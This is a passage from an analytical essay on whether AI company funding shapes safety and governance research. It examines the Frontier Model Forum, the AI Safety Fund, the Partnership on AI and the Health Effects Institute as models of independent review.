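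This shows that company money is common at four leading universities, but not that it changed anyone's work, because Abdalla and Abdalla did not compare the topics of funded and unfunded researchers. The comparison with tobacco is also limited, because cigarette makers spent decades disputing evidence that their product killed people, while several AI companies openly warn that theirs could be dangerous.

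*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss and colleagues, 2025) looked directly at research topics. It classified 1,178 of 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025, about one in eight, as work on safety and reliability. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities.

The companies increasingly focused on work done before a model's release, especially testing it and training it to behave as intended. They gave less attention to problems that appear once a model is in use, such as bias. Strauss and colleagues found large gaps in research on health care, finance, misinformation, addictive features, copyright, and false statements by models. They recommended giving outside researchers more data on how people use AI products.

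All five companies belong to the FMF, so its agenda looks much like an extension of their own research. The study is a limited guide to their motives. Companies may study problems that arise in use without publishing the work, particularly if it involves private conversations or a lawsuit. Some of the university researchers probably also had company funding, which would blur the comparison. Sorting papers by topic also involves judgement, since a paper on false statements could count as testing or as a problem in use.

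The FMF's 2026 output follows the same pattern. None of its eight publications between January and July focused on any of the gaps Strauss and colleagues identified.

The AI Safety Fund's preference for released models doesn't necessarily fill any of the gap, because researchers can test a released model in a laboratory without studying the people who use it. A researcher can ask a chatbot 1,000 medical questions and count the errors, but would need the company's usage records or a separate study of patients to find out how many patients acted on a wrong answer.

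### Safeguards, and why they fall short

The Partnership on AI's main corporate funding is unrestricted, so a company can't pay for a favourable report on its own product. But it can still give less the following year, and staff know that a cut could threaten their jobs.

The Partnership on AI's rules protect its research results from company influence better than they protect its choice of topics. Directors must stay out of individual projects, but the Partnership says they approve its overall research and strategic framework, so company directors can help choose the broad subjects. Because they hold only half the seats, they would apparently need at least one non-profit director's support to win a contested vote.

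Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020. It said that civil society groups had a shrinking role there, and that it had not seen the Partnership change member companies' attitudes or lead them to consult such groups systematically. Access Now also supported banning some uses of facial recognition, which went further than the Partnership's approach.

Access Now's resignation reflects one group's judgement, and many other non-profits stayed. The group's main complaint was not that companies had suppressed a report. Equal board seats and unrestricted money can keep companies from dictating what an organisation publishes, but they don't make the companies act on those publications.

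While the Meridian Institute, an outside administrator, ran the AI Safety Fund, it could reject a proposal that a company liked or give money to the funders' critics. But the companies and their fellow donors had already chosen the main subject. At the launch in October 2023, they said the fund would focus on new ways to test models and probe them for dangerous abilities. The Meridian Institute also said it would work "in partnership with" the Frontier Model Forum, which later called the fund's mission "aligned with" its own.

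An administrator in this position can protect the choice of grantees and the results, but it has less power over the research topic. It also needs to outlast the grants, and Meridian did not.

**Philanthropic co-funders.** Other donors could in principle insist on subjects that the companies would avoid, but their influence depends partly on their shares of the money, which are unpublished. Two of the AISF's four philanthropic funders have ties to the industry, though they may well disagree with the companies. Tallinn was an early investor in both DeepMind and Anthropic, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. The Packard and McGovern foundations look more independent.

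As another protection, applicants to the three calls for proposals could let the AISF share strong proposals with other philanthropists, so an idea that did not suit the fund had some chance of being funded elsewhere.

**Public money and separate review.** The Health Effects Institute, a Boston non-profit that studies air pollution, has stronger protections against funder influence than any of these AI bodies. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and vehicle and engine makers set it up in 1980, when the two sides often distrusted each other's science. Its first chair was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate prosecutor. The EPA and the manufacturers have traditionally split its core budget about equally.

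The institute separates the sponsors from the research in four steps:

1. A Research Committee of outside scientists invites proposals and selects studies, under a board that does not represent the sponsors.
2. The same committee follows each study while the researchers carry it out.
3. A separate Review Committee, which had no part in choosing or supervising the study, assesses the final report and writes a commentary on it.
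4. The institute publishes the report and the commentary, whichever side they help.

The third step matters because scientists who chose a study and supervised it for three years may be reluctant to call it a failure.

The institute's best-known test came in the 1990s, after two large American studies linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths. The EPA relied on the studies for stricter limits, and industry groups demanded the underlying data. Harvard University, which had led one of the studies, asked the institute to arrange an independent reanalysis. In 2000, the new team confirmed the main findings, although industry had helped fund the institute and many companies had wanted a different answer.

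The sponsors still have some influence over topics, since the institute asks for their views when it plans its research. Carmakers and the EPA both want to know how harmful exhaust fumes are, but they may be less interested in whether cities would be healthier with fewer cars.

The institute's funding, historically about $10 million a year in total, is also vulnerable because the public half depends on spending decisions by Congress and the EPA. If the government cuts its share, the institute must shrink, find other donors or rely more on the manufacturers, and relying more on them would weaken the balance that makes it credible.

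An AI version would need a government willing to fund it for years and companies willing to give up control over which studies are done. The FMF could copy the separate review committee sooner and at little cost. It already has experts check its work for dangerous information. It could name these reviewers, include people from outside the member firms, and publish their comments with anything hazardous removed.
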